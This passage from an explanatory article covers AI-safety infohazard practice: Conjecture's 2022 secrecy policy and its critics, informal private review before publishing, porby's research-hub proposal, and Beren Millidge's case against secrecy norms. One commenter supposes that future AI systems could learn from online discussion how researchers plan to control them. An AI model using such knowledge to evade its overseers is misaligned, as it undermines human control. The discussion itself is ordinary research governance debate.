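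The coordinator decided whether a leak was intentional. Conjecture acknowledged that Leahy could do this alone, but said that everyone who knew the secret would see how he had handled it, so his reputation would be at stake. If Leahy himself was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case. Alfour was next in the line of succession, followed by Black and then a research lead. Conjecture might also bring in outsiders, drawing on the trusted sources.

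That is a weak check on the chief executive. Alfour had founded the company with him, the outside review was optional, and no reviewers had been appointed. The members of the secret group could watch, but the policy gave them no vote, and their duty of secrecy would limit what they could say if they thought the verdict was wrong.

All staff were to discuss the policy every quarter, when project leads would also update their access lists. Conjecture wanted these reviews to fix unclear or contradictory rules and add rules that promote safety. It put less emphasis on removing rules that slowed research for no benefit, although staff could suggest any change. Conjecture also promised to revisit the clause on choosing disclosure levels after some months and write better guidelines, but the stand-alone copy of the policy doesn't include this promise.

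### What early readers criticised

The most detailed criticism on LessWrong came from a commenter at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the site. They called the policy fairly thoughtful but worried that it would slow Conjecture down. They opposed decisions by consensus in any organisation that has to move fast, and wanted one person to be responsible for deciding whether to move a project from secret to private. Failing that, they suggested letting a certain number of people overrule whoever decided.

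Another commenter noticed that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to release it. Suppose a release is a good idea and each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that everyone agrees is 81% for a group of two, 59% for five, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. Conjecture used the same multiplication for leaks, so each new member makes a secret both more likely to leak and less likely to be released properly.

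Members would presumably talk before they voted, so the real chance of approval wouldn't fall as fast, but one determined person could still block a release. The commenter called the problem a minor bug and wanted a rule whose results depended less on group size. If four-fifths of the members had to agree, for example, a group of five would approve the release 92% of the time and a group of thirty 97%. The commenter also thought the existing rule gave small groups too much power, because two researchers and the coordinator could open a secret to the whole company, while one person in a group of thirty could prevent it.

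The unanimity rule also gives a team a reason to exclude a cautious colleague, who would gain a veto over any later release, even though the team may need that colleague's judgement most.

The Lightcone commenter expected the external trusted sources to be even slower. Lightcone's working assumption was that every outside party moves too slowly, and a review that ought to take days could take months. The commenter still wanted to keep the reviewers, and suggested asking them to agree in advance to vote within a fixed time, such as a month.

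The commenter saw a similar danger inside the company. A coordinator who has power over many projects but little daily contact with them tends to delay them all. Researchers might put off asking to include someone because the coordinator is always busy, then find that the new person would have saved them months. So the commenter suggested some rough deadlines for the coordinator.

| Request | Proposed response time |
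|---|---|
| Tell a particular person about a private project | Same day, ideally within 3 hours |
| Add a collaborator to a secret project | 2 days |
| Change a project's disclosure level | An opinion within 5 working days, and a refusal or the start of the change within 2 weeks |

These deadlines would have reduced secrecy only slightly, because they limit only how long a decision takes. But they would have been hard to meet in difficult cases, and a coordinator in a hurry might simply have refused.

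The same commenter doubted that only one person should know all the secrets. Conjecture had presented this as an advantage, since whoever ran the company would know everything it was working on or had decided to avoid. The commenter replied that it is very hard to think through a strategy with nobody to discuss it with, and recommended that two people know all the secrets. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, this would add little risk to each secret. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, adding a sixth member to a group of five lowers the chance that it stays secret from 77% to 74%. The larger risk is that two people could then each give away everything. A second person would also make succession easier, because Alfour was next in line but the rules gave him no access to a secret project unless he was on its list.

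The commenter made these points tentatively, writing that they didn't really know what to do about secrecy and found it very burdensome themselves.

Conjecture also posted the policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader worried that researchers who talked less would get less done, and that this could do more harm than the leaks the policy prevented. Conjecture had considered this, writing that sharing information helps researchers and prevents duplicated work, and that 99% of ideas are "brain food" whose whole value lies in being shared. But it published no estimate of how much research it expected to lose, although the reader assumed it had made one. Beren Millidge later developed the same worry into a general case against secrecy.

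Neither comment thread shows a reply from Conjecture to these criticisms.

Roman Leventov, who had asked LessWrong in November 2022 for the field's best infohazard policy, thought Conjecture's was mostly a process. He wanted help deciding whether a particular idea was dangerous, and why. He wondered whether Conjecture had also written criteria and was keeping them private or secret.

The policy set no clear threshold for how likely a project had to be to advance capabilities before it was kept secret. The induction-heads paper, for example, contained a new theory but no faster training code or new training technique, and nobody could have been sure in advance that the theory would help anyone build a better model. Under the rule that anything that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as a secret, Conjecture would have had to keep the project secret, along with most other work on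 how networks learn. Yet one of the policy's example scenarios lets an employee talk freely about an idea that helps alignment and probably won't advance capabilities, and tells anyone in doubt to ask the project lead or the coordinator. A researcher who thought the risk was small could therefore discuss the work openly, while a more worried colleague would take the same project to Leahy.

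## How the policy worked at Conjecture

Conjecture published its rules but very little about how its staff applied them. The evidence comes from the company's leaders, a few former employees, and outsiders who mostly relied on the published text. Nobody appears to have publicly described how any one project went through the whole procedure.

### The company's account

The fullest report is *Conjecture* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective on the company's first eight months, published on 23 November 2022, about four months after the policy. Conjecture had made the policy binding on all employees. It had also hoped that other organisations would adopt something similar, but this had mostly failed. Many people and organisations were "verbally supportive", but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. Leahy and colleagues knew of only one that had privately established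 such a policy, and they didn't name it. They also noted that releases of more capable AI continued "with no signs of slowing down".

MIRI had made nondisclosure its default in 2018, so they presumably meant a policy with comparably detailed rules. The low uptake mattered because Conjecture had expected shared rules to help organisations trust each other with secrets. With one private adopter, its staff still had to agree on terms from scratch with almost everyone else they wanted to talk to.

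Leahy and colleagues gave no figures on the policy in use, such as how often staff asked for a secret project or whether anyone had leaked information. But their plans for publishing hint at how strictly they interpreted it. They thought they had spent too long polishing their posts, partly to impress funders and partly for fear of embarrassment, and promised to publish rougher work more often while keeping infohazards siloed. They also urged other organisations to share short experiments and unfinished results, because conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced them that a lot of useful knowledge was going unpublished.

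Conjecture published several interpretability results around this time, although a strict reading of the rules would have kept secret most work on how networks learn until outside reviewers approved its release. One commenter on the retrospective described the company's method as two-week research sprints, so a month-long outside review would have lasted longer than the research. The most likely explanation is that staff treated most interpretability work as safe from the start, though the company never said so.

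The retrospective also gives some indirect evidence of what the secret projects had achieved. Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Leahy had access to every secret project, so this judgement probably covered them too, which suggests that Conjecture had no secret alignment breakthrough in November 2022. It is much weaker evidence about capabilities, because a secret method for faster training would not have counted as progress on alignment, and the policy would have forbidden them to mention it.

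Ben Pace commented that he found the policy thoughtful, although he disagreed with some of it. When Conjecture's staff visited his offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, his main advice was to publish more so that he and others could evaluate the company's ideas. He was glad that the company had since done "a bunch of that" and thought it could do more.

### No published follow-up

When the policy first appeared, a LessWrong reader asked for an update in about six months so that others could learn how the rules worked out, and noted the irony that an update might itself leak something. Apart from the paragraph in the retrospective, Conjecture doesn't seem to have published one. There is no public sign of a completed quarterly review, a punishment for a leak, or a vote by the external trusted sources, and it isn't clear that anyone agreed to serve as one.

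Some of this may still have happened. The quarterly reviews were internal meetings, and full statistics would have revealed how many secret projects there were. But the company could have named its outside reviewers, or reported whether it had changed any rules after a review, without describing any project. Announcing that a particular post had passed outside review would have been riskier, because readers would learn that somebody had once thought the post dangerous.

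### People who left

Several people who may have known secrets soon left Conjecture. The two researchers who wrote together as "janus" left in late 2022. Their theory of language models as simulators was among the company's most popular work. Many of the interpretability researchers left later, after the company changed its research agenda. None of these people seems to have published an account of the policy, though Beren Millidge, another former employee, later wrote against strong secrecy norms. There is also a separate report about chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

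The others' silence is hard to interpret. Conjecture's nondisclosure agreements probably wouldn't stop a former employee from complaining that the coordinator took too long to answer, but a careful person might stay quiet rather than risk breaching one. The others might also have had nothing to complain about.

The departures also raise the chance of a leak under the company's own arithmetic, because people who leave still know what they learned there. The policy accounts for this in projects that go from private to secret, with a separate list of people who no longer work on them. Suppose a secret project has five members, and two of them leave and are replaced. Seven people now know the secret. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that nobody leaks falls from 77% to 70%.

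### The chief executive as the only full witness

In June 2023, two anonymous critics posted a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought its infohazard policy was a fairly standard way to divide up research, like those used at hedge funds or in classified projects. But they considered it one of the most restrictive among AI companies, and stricter than they would recommend.

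The critics worried most about the power the policy gave Leahy. Only he could see all of the company's work, while staff worked in separate compartments and might not know the details of a large part of it, or even that it existed. The critics feared that employees would be less able to judge or challenge the company's strategy, and might not know whether Conjecture was adding to the risks from AI.

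For example, six teams might each find a small improvement to training. Each team could reasonably decide that its own result was harmless, and only the coordinator could notice that the six together made training much cheaper. If he didn't notice, or didn't mind, nobody else could raise the alarm. A second person with access to all the secrets, as the Lightcone commenter had suggested, would also have helped with this.

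The critics inferred this danger from the published rules and didn't report that it had happened. They wrote that they were unsure how serious the problem was because they didn't know how secretive the company was internally. Employees on a secret project would still know what they were building, so the argument is strongest for risks that appear only when someone combines several projects.

Leahy, who had access to every secret, was also one of Conjecture's most visible representatives. According to the critics, he gave many interviews and did a lot of outreach to British policymakers and to capabilities researchers at other prominent AI companies. He was therefore often talking to people who could have used the secrets he knew. In 2022, a LessWrong reader had suggested that Conjecture write official statements about capabilities in advance, check them for indirect leaks and have staff rehearse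 them, so that nobody would have to judge mid-conversation what a sentence revealed. The reader admitted that a collection of such statements would be highly sensitive. Whether Conjecture adopted the idea is unknown, and there is no public report that Leahy let anything slip.

### Would the policy last?

The critics also doubted that the policy would survive commercial pressure. As far as they knew, either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They believed that the founders controlled most of the voting shares and that venture capitalists owned about a third of the company.

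They pointed to Leahy's changing views on releasing language models. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he planned to publish his attempt at a full-size replica of OpenAI's GPT-2. Others persuaded him to wait, and he released it a week after OpenAI released its own. By 2021 he was arguing that public releases of large models would help alignment research. In February 2022, five months before Conjecture's policy came out, EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters.

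This record is fairly weak evidence, because releasing a trained model is different from publishing an idea for training better ones. Someone could consistently favour the first and oppose the second, especially if the model is well behind the best. The critics found Leahy's arguments for release plausible. Their point about control doesn't depend on his record, though, because a policy is secure only while the main decision-maker, who can cancel it, remains committed to it. They recommended "springing governance", in which voting control passes to an independent board after a trigger such as a certain company valuation or signs that AGI is imminent. That would protect an infohazard policy only if the board wanted to keep it.

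### The withheld research agenda

The secrecy affected outsiders most clearly after November 2022, when Conjecture turned to an agenda called cognitive emulation. Conjecture aimed to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in human-like steps, instead of systems that give good answers for reasons people can't follow. It hoped these systems could reach human-level ability while remaining transparent and controllable.

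The critics considered this extremely ambitious but couldn't assess it properly, because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. They said the company had not answered other readers who had asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the agenda.

Conjecture's caution was understandable, because a workable plan for human-level AI would be valuable to any company that wanted to build it, including one that didn't care about the safety features. But the secrecy also prevented other alignment researchers from pointing out mistakes, and it left funders and job applicants to rely on the company's own opinion of its plan.

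The critics suggested that Conjecture publish more technical detail unless it had specific infohazards in mind, in which case it could show the details to a small pool of trusted alignment researchers for outside evaluation. Unlike the policy's external trusted sources, these researchers would have judged the quality of the research. The same people could have filled both roles, and a favourable verdict would have given outsiders some reason to believe in a plan they couldn't read.

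The same post includes a response from Conjecture's leaders, who called the assessment "a hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, so they didn't address the coordinator's power or the proposed pool of evaluators. But they objected to the claim that the company was closed. They wrote that in August 2022 they had discussed their strategy with the team of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, and about 15 regrantors, who recommend grants on a funder's behalf. They described this as a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organisation had gone through. They offered to publish those discussions if the other participants consented, and to debate their strategy with anyone.

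The audit could have served some of the same purpose as the critics' pool. But it took place about three months before the new agenda began, and its participants were involved in deciding whether to fund the company. Conjecture also accused the critics of relying on confidential material from those discussions. The critics denied this and said over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions, but they removed two details that might have come from the discussions.

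Conjecture also complained that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. The critics replied that there was little public information to engage with. Both complaints were fair, in large part because of the infohazard policy.

Conjecture released more information later. In October 2023, it introduced cognitive emulation on its website in general terms, as a way to learn and copy the patterns of human thought behind ordinary work. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. In December 2024, Conjecture posted tutorials for making simple games and web apps with a programming tool called Tactics. On the *Tactics* product page, the company calls the tool "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and promises that users can review every step of what their software does.

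Within two years of the critique, outsiders could try out part of the approach. That doesn't show whether Conjecture was right to withhold the details, since the parts it released may never have been dangerous, or it may have kept the dangerous parts back. Conjecture didn't say which earlier secrets, if any, it had made public.

### Changes to the text

The stand-alone version of the policy on Conjecture's website is still dated July 2022, but it differs from the original post in several places.

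| Subject | Original post | Stand-alone version |
|---|---|---|
| Who succeeds the coordinator | Leahy, Alfour, Black, then a research lead, all by first name | CEO, CSO, CTO, then research leads |
| Who succeeds him, in the section on violations | The same first names | The same first names |
| Possible outside reviewers | Four people, none confirmed | No names |
| Example of a group that shares a private project | Conjecture and Redwood, another alignment organisation | No example |
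| Where staff may not post private information | LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, or a paper | Forums, or a paper |
| Promise to write better guidelines on disclosure levels | Included | Missing |
| Scenarios and advice for staff | Included | Missing |

Most of these changes look like incomplete tidying for a general audience, since one chain of succession now uses job titles and the other still uses names. Using job titles is useful because the chain still works when people leave. But Conjecture still names Leahy as the coordinator in this version.

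None of the main criticisms from 2022 led to a change in the policy's text, which still requires unanimity, sets no deadlines and gives only one person access to everything. The company may have fixed some of these problems in practice without updating its website.

### Conjecture in 2026

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. CEOInterviews' online profile *Connor Leahy* describes him as the company's former chief executive and as US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

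The company itself seems to have continued at least into that year. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a page of company-register data from January 2026, lists Leahy as the only officer, with accounts filed up to the end of 2024. Built In's *Conjecture*, an undated company profile that was still online in June 2026, describes a London company with 17 employees that sells cognitive emulation to large businesses. The critics had counted at least 22 employees in 2023. The latest evidence of the company's work is from August 2025, when it was looking for new partners for Tactics.

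It is not publicly known whether the infohazard policy is still in force. Conjecture still had the original post on its website in August 2026, with no note that it had replaced or withdrawn the rules. If the rules still apply, the coordinator would seem to be the new chief executive, going by job title, but the text names Leahy, who now works elsewhere.

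## Private review by trusted researchers before posting

Conjecture could write rules for its own staff, but independent researchers have no infohazard coordinator to ask. Those who may have found a capabilities insight are usually advised to show it to a few trusted people before posting it. This review is informal and requires no membership, and the author still decides what to publish.

### What the advice says

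Andrew Critch, then on leave from MIRI, described the practice in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). Aguirre had wondered what he should do if he became convinced that superintelligence was probably less than ten years away. Critch advised him, as he would anyone with a potentially dangerous idea, not to blog about it right away but to "find three close, trusted individuals that you think reason well about human extinction risk". They should think about the consequences and whom to tell next. After a few days the circle can grow, much as software companies release a new feature to a few users first. It keeps growing until the idea is clearly harmless or someone has worked out what the danger is and how to deal with it.

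Critch thought even a little worry should be enough to make people ask trusted researchers before posting. If 100 people each release an idea with a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is about 63%, even though each 1% risk feels like almost none.

A company can withdraw a faulty feature but not an idea, so the choice of the first few readers matters a lot.

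Shorter versions of the advice appear in question threads, most of which are about dangerous ideas in general. In *What constitutes an infohazard*, a LessWrong thread, one commenter advised "just share it with a couple of people first", with a disclaimer, and asking them whether the theory makes sense. In *How to disclose a new x risk*, which is about newly discovered threats to humanity, someone recommended against including "particular details in the first instance". Another person suggested approaching someone senior at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, because it was used to such questions.

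The newcomer who posted *How to navigate potential infohazards* couldn't tell whether their ideas were absurd or useful, and hesitated even to type them into a search engine or a chatbot. Geoffrey Miller suggested asking very vague questions in public and gradually making them more specific, until the newcomer had an answer or an expert called for caution. This is risky for a capabilities insight, since the right expert may not be reading and the questions may lead others to the insight. The same gradual approach is safer in private messages.

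Some people share their results privately instead of publishing them. *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* encourages researchers to do projects even if they can't publish the results, because they will understand more themselves and can tell a few trusted friends in alignment.

### The procedure, with an example

Taken together, the advice suggests a procedure like this:

1. Describe the idea without its key detail. Say what area it belongs to, how large the effect seems and why it might help alignment.
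2. Choose a reviewer who knows enough machine learning to judge the idea and has no strong reason to exploit it.
3. Agree on confidentiality before sending the rest. The reviewer should know whom they may tell and how to store the document.
4. Ask specific questions. Is the idea already known? Would it work in large models? Who would gain most from it?
5. Publish the idea, trim it, delay it or drop it.

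The vague first message also protects the reviewer, who may already be working on something similar. A reviewer who read the details and later published their own version could appear to have stolen or leaked the idea.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) adapts a model by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to judge whether to publish a result. The adapted model multiplies three ratios, each comparing alignment with capabilities: how many researchers would use the result, how much progress it would give them, and how much good or harm that progress would do. If the product is above 1, publishing does more good than harm.

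Suppose an independent researcher finds that showing a language model its training texts in a certain order makes it store related facts together, so its internals are easier to read. Training also takes 20% less computation. She writes to someone who used to train large models and now works at a nonprofit. She mentions a training method that might help interpretability and save computation, but not the order of the texts. After he agrees to tell nobody and to answer within two weeks, she sends him the method.

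The reviewer knows several papers on ordering training data, but none that use her rule. He doubts the saving would hold in larger models, so she tests one ten times the size and still saves 18%. The idea therefore seems to be new and to work.

He guesses that 30 alignment researchers and 600 capabilities researchers would use it, a ratio of 0.05. He thinks each alignment researcher would make four times as much progress from it as each capabilities researcher, but that progress in capabilities does twice as much harm as the same amount of progress in alignment does good. The ratio of benefit to harm is therefore 0.05 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so she shouldn't publish the full result.

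They then consider a trimmed version, in which she releases her trained models and her measurements of where they store facts, but not the ordering rule or the saving. Interpretability researchers would still learn most of what they need, while capabilities researchers would learn very little. If the ratio of progress rises from 4 to 100, the product becomes 2.5, and she publishes the trimmed version. But nobody else can then train such models to check her result.

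The decision depends heavily on the guesses. With 300 alignment readers instead of 30, the full post would break even. *The Security Mindset* concedes that hard numbers are "essentially impossible to conjure". A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights help alignment more than capabilities, and expected people to find out only years after publication. Reviewers can probably judge more reliably whether an idea is already known, because they can check the literature.

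### The 2022 proposal for a private research hub

About six weeks after Conjecture published its policy, the pseudonymous researcher porby proposed a more organised system in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022). porby understood that some researchers already shared sensitive work through informal social networks, such as by passing Google Docs around, but thought these networks were hard to scale safely. porby also wanted the system to help people coordinate, whereas Conjecture's policy was mainly about containing information.

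The post imagines three people whom the existing networks fail:

- An independent researcher discovers a trick that makes a small model, trained on a workstation, outperform a leading OpenAI model of the time. The trick might help alignment, but the researcher has no trusted contacts.
- Another independent researcher wants to start a project that draws on an obscure area of capabilities research. Asking in public whether anyone has already done it might draw attention to that area.
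- An employee of a large technology company sees that an internal finding could help alignment. The company won't pursue it and won't release it either, because it might reveal future products.

A trusted friend could help the independent researchers, but the employee would also need the company's permission. porby therefore wanted legal confidentiality as well as technical security.

The proposed system was a central hub where anyone could easily submit a question, a paper or code, but few people could read the submissions. Each submission would have its own access requirements, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive ones. Some of these readers would have to monitor new submissions and advise people who couldn't see them. For example, a reader might notice that two researchers were duplicating each other's work and put them in touch.

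porby didn't intend the hub as a "repository of doom", and thought ordinary security would do. A company that wanted secrets would find it easier to hire a senior person from a competitor than to attack the hub. porby was more concerned that companies might treat anyone with access as legally "tainted", since it could be hard to show later that such a person had come up with an idea independently. The hub might also encourage more research that touches on capabilities. porby thought this was a smaller problem, because it would mostly encourage people who had been too cautious to do such work before.

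porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They thought that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had, and there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the work of coordinating. porby also expected people at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. Without volunteers, someone would have to pay highly trusted researchers to coordinate instead of doing research. porby concluded that there was still an important gap but that this proposal didn't fill it well.

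The poll is better evidence of the supply of coordinators than of demand for the hub. People porby could identify as trusted and well informed probably already had colleagues to ask, so they were unlikely to need the hub themselves.

One commenter disagreed with porby's conclusion and proposed a simpler version in January 2023. An alignment lab or group of labs would open a single private workspace to independent researchers who signed a nondisclosure agreement. Everyone inside could read everything, so nobody would have to connect people across access levels. The commenter couldn't imagine it going unused, since at least three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem. But many more people would then be able to leak each idea.

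In another reply, a commenter called for an encrypted or offline library, because future AI systems might learn from online discussions how researchers planned to control them. porby agreed that keeping such material out of training data took little effort and was worthwhile, but didn't want to make the hub much harder to use for that reason.

There is no public sign that anyone built either system. A later LessWrong post urging people to share AI insights only in private said that no infrastructure for doing so existed. porby also considered a simple register of people willing to answer questions, similar to the list a commenter had suggested to Vanessa Kosoy in 2020.

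### Waiting for someone else to publish

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes recommends a test that doesn't need a reviewer. He asks whether capabilities researchers will find and publish the idea anyway before they build transformative AI. If so, it may make sense to keep quiet and work on something else until they publish it. Keeping quiet also avoids wasting anyone's time if the idea is wrong.

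Byrnes gives a longer argument in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). Other alignment researchers sometimes ask him how he expects people to build AGI, and he declines to discuss some parts because his opinions are either wrong or might bring AGI closer. They protest that the answer would help them do safety research. In the comments, he supposes that he has "Secret Knowledge X", a key ingredient for AGI that would let someone else work out "Alignment Idea Y". He argues that somebody will publish X sooner or later, and the other person can develop Y then. Until that happens, he says, there is plenty of other alignment work to do, including planning for different possibilities for X.

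A company such as DeepMind might also discover X and keep it secret. Byrnes would be happy with that, because the company's safety team could work on Y and its lead over competitors would let it go more slowly. That assumes the company would use its lead for safety.

Byrnes could tell the other researcher in confidence, but he may not know that researcher well, or the researcher may want to publish their own work. He also calls secrets "a giant awful mess" and doesn't want to burden people with them.

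One commenter thought that his opponents rejected the idea of infohazards because they believed nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it. A more serious difficulty comes from Byrnes's own post, where he argues that conceptual research can take years however many people work on it, and that researchers will be very rushed once AGI is close. If Y is that kind of research, someone who waits for X may start too late.

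Suppose Y takes five years, somebody else will publish X in four years, and AGI can't arrive until three years after X is public. The table shows how much time researchers would have for Y before AGI arrives.

| What Byrnes does with X | If X is the last missing ingredient | If another obstacle delays AGI until year 7 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for someone else to publish | 3 years | 3 years |
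| Publishes now | 3 years | 7 years |
| Shares it privately, with no leak | 7 years | 7 years |

If X is the last missing ingredient for AGI, publishing it now gives Y no extra time and takes four years away from all other alignment research, so waiting is better. If something else is holding AGI back, waiting takes four years away from Y with no benefit. Sharing X privately allows enough time in both cases, which is the best reason to put up with the trouble of keeping it secret.

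Byrnes decides case by case and finds it stressful. He has written that he never knows, and never will, whether his decisions are right, but he still prefers this approach to a blanket policy.

### Where private review breaks down

Private review depends on the time of a few people. In *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, Tamsin Leake describes wanting to share some posts with only a limited audience, having judged them potentially dangerous, either alone or with trusted peers. Leake would have trusted Eliezer Yudkowsky to read any of them, but couldn't keep sending links to him and everyone else. So Leake sent unlisted posts to the few trusted people it was socially acceptable to message, and wished for a platform where authors could choose who reads each post.

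If 300 authors each sent four drafts a year to three reviewers, each reviewer in a pool of 20 would get 180 drafts a year, or about one every two days. Sending only the most worrying one in 20 would reduce that to nine a year, but authors would then have to pick out the dangerous drafts themselves, which is what they wanted help with. One person in *What constitutes an infohazard* thought that an author had probably not found anything dangerous enough to justify a reviewer's time, but was dissatisfied with that answer.

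The same person suggested that a chatbot could look for standard philosophical errors in such ideas. Language models can now also search for earlier work to check whether an idea is already known. However, an author who uses a commercial chatbot sends the idea to an AI company. A model that runs on the author's own computer avoids this, though it may be less capable.

Newcomers have the most trouble finding a reviewer. One told porby that they wanted feedback to avoid useless directions, and offered to record their work in a private channel that a mentor could read at any time, but didn't know whom to add. porby recommended training programmes such as AI Safety Camp, contacts at grantmakers and polite messages to strangers, who could decide for themselves whether to answer. For ideas that were both questionable and little known, porby suggested working on something else, as porby had done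 several times. In biosecurity, which has the same problem, someone proposed a hotline that newcomers could use to text a trusted person.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought that newcomers shouldn't need a reviewer. In reply to *The Security Mindset*, he wrote that telling people to check with someone more experienced can cause a lot of social anxiety. He said he would publish fewer posts if he felt he had to run each one past someone like Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. The post's author answered that a quick assessment takes only a few minutes and that a mistake could be irreversible. Another commenter replied that almost any internet comment is irreversible, so the author also had to show that the expected harm was large. The author later added a note agreeing with Nanda, saying they had been too new to judge how dangerous their research was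 and that their caution had slowed their progress.

A commenter who thought that alignment research had done serious harm by speeding up capabilities also agreed with Nanda. The commenter worried more about longtime researchers who had made progress on the main problems of AGI. If that is right, the people who most need a review usually have someone to ask. But private review can only restrain people who already take the risk seriously, and capabilities researchers who see no danger in publishing probably produce most capabilities insights.

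Reviewers who are the author's friends are also likely to miss the same dangers. If three reviewers each recognise 70% of dangerous ideas and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of them. But suppose half the dangerous ideas are of a familiar kind, and each reviewer recognises 95% of those and 45% of the rest. Each still recognises 70% overall, but all three miss about 8%, even if their mistakes are independent within each kind. A reviewer with a different background would help more than another close colleague, but may also be more likely to disagree with the others, leaving the author to decide whose judgement should prevail.

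Every reviewer could also leak the idea. By Conjecture's arithmetic, if each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody leaks is 86% with three reviewers and 36% with 20, a number Critch's method allows. Leaving out the key detail at first reduces this risk, because people who decline to review the idea never learn that detail.

Authors rarely describe such reviews in public. *The Security Mindset* says its author was showing a piece of research to someone more experienced, fearing it could increase the risk of extreme suffering, but doesn't report the verdict. It is hard to find anyone who said in 2025 or 2026 that reviewers had persuaded them to cut or drop a capabilities insight. This may still have happened, since readers don't see dropped posts, and thanking a reviewer for a cut could itself be an attention hazard.

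## Beren Millidge's case against strong secrecy norms

In August 2023, Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher, argued in an essay on his website that alignment researchers hide too many ideas and so never find out which of them are worthless. When he entered the field, he was "pretty sold" on keeping potentially dangerous ideas secret, but he turned fairly strongly against the practice after seeing how it worked. He now thinks researchers should keep ideas secret only in exceptional cases.

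Millidge first acknowledges that real infohazards exist, and that someone who has found a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it. For most of the essay, he also assumes that the damage from secrecy comes from honest mistakes and ordinary social life, not from bad intentions.

Millidge says he has observed all the problems on his list. He supports some with descriptions of what people did and the rest with only general arguments.

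| Subject | What he describes seeing | What he argues |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | People who think an idea is dangerous rarely search the literature properly | They overrate how new and powerful their ideas are |
| Status | Access to secret ideas becomes tied up with status, at work and socially | People have a reason to call their ideas dangerous by default |
| Power | No particular case | Leaders can use secrecy to isolate staff or threaten whistleblowers |
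| Progress | No particular case | A small trusted group won't produce most of the insights that alignment needs |

He gives no counts and describes none of the secret ideas. He doesn't name Conjecture or any other organisation, so readers can't tell how much of this happened there. One LessWrong reader who sympathised with the essay still didn't know what kind of idea it was about.

### The incentive to call an idea dangerous

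Millidge's central argument is about incentives. Someone who claims to have an idea too dangerous to share implies that they are clever enough to have found it and responsible enough to keep it quiet. Because listeners can't examine the idea, they can't refute the claim or think less of the person who made it. People can therefore gain status at no risk by making such claims, so they make too many. Some of these claims are sincere and others cynical, and a few people may have no idea to hide at all.

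The incentive to claim that an idea is dangerous depends heavily on the risk of exposure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher gains one unit of status if people believe the claim, and loses four if they find out it was wrong. If everyone's ideas are eventually tested in public, making the claim raises the researcher's expected status only when the idea is more than 80% likely to be as dangerous as it looks. If secrecy cuts the chance of exposing a false claim to 10%, making the claim about even a worthless idea gains half a unit on average. Below a 20% chance of exposure, the claim always raises expected status.

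Millidge compares this to a market. Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, betting that its price will fall, and this pushes the price down. Nobody can criticize an idea they aren't allowed to see, so if it is overrated, it stays that way. In an analogy he calls "highly uncharitable", socialist intellectuals at a party all claim to have ideas for billion-dollar companies that they are too principled to start. They might be right, but nobody should believe them without evidence.

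The lack of feedback doesn't by itself explain why people would err towards secrecy. Steven Byrnes agrees that feedback is poor, and that someone can misjudge infohazards for a very long time without noticing. But that person could just as easily publish too much. Millidge attributes the bias towards secrecy to status, but researchers also earn status by publishing. Someone whose career depends on papers has a reason to decide that a dangerous result is safe.

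Which incentive is stronger depends on the audience. One commenter pointed out that many people find the idea of such a discovery preposterous and hear the claim as a grab for status, so their reaction is roughly "Know your station!" Millidge's mechanism therefore works only if listeners already believe that a lone researcher could find something dangerous, as many people in the alignment community do.

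The argument also depends on people mentioning their secrets. If Conjecture's staff had all obeyed the rule against doing so, a secret would have earned them little admiration outside the project. But the other members and the coordinator would still have known who was on the list, and they included the people whose opinion mattered most for a career at the company.

### Effects on colleagues

The most direct harm of secrecy is the loss of feedback. Outsiders can't point out that an idea is obviously wrong or already published. Millidge says he often found one of these problems when he finally heard a secret. Even a well-informed listener may misjudge an idea without an experiment, because many clever proposals in machine learning fail in practice and many successful ones sounded stupid at first. But good experiments are slow and fiddly, and people in the alignment community often look down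 on them as capabilities work.

A researcher who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to spend days searching the literature to see whether it is new. But someone who repeatedly skips that search will remember a series of dangerous discoveries and conclude that such discoveries are easy to make.

Millidge says some people cite infohazards as a reason not to share even public machine-learning papers. This probably makes the problem worse, since people who read less of the literature are more likely to mistake an old idea for a new one.

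Inside an organisation, people who can't tell colleagues what they are working on become isolated. They also lose the chance to find a mistake by explaining the problem aloud.

Millidge also thinks that secrecy implies distrust. He argues that an alignment organisation should trust its employees by default, since otherwise it should not have hired them. He calls this a minor point, and it is weaker than his others. Conjecture's rules were mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks, and a company can trust an employee's motives while worrying that he talks too freely. Staff who are left off an access list may still feel distrusted.

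Access to secrets can also become a mark of status. Senior people see more secrets, and a place on a secret project shows that the company trusts someone. Employees who have a worrying idea report it to a manager, who decides how dangerous it is. Millidge would accept this if the most senior people were also the best judges of danger, but he thinks status usually takes priority over good judgement.

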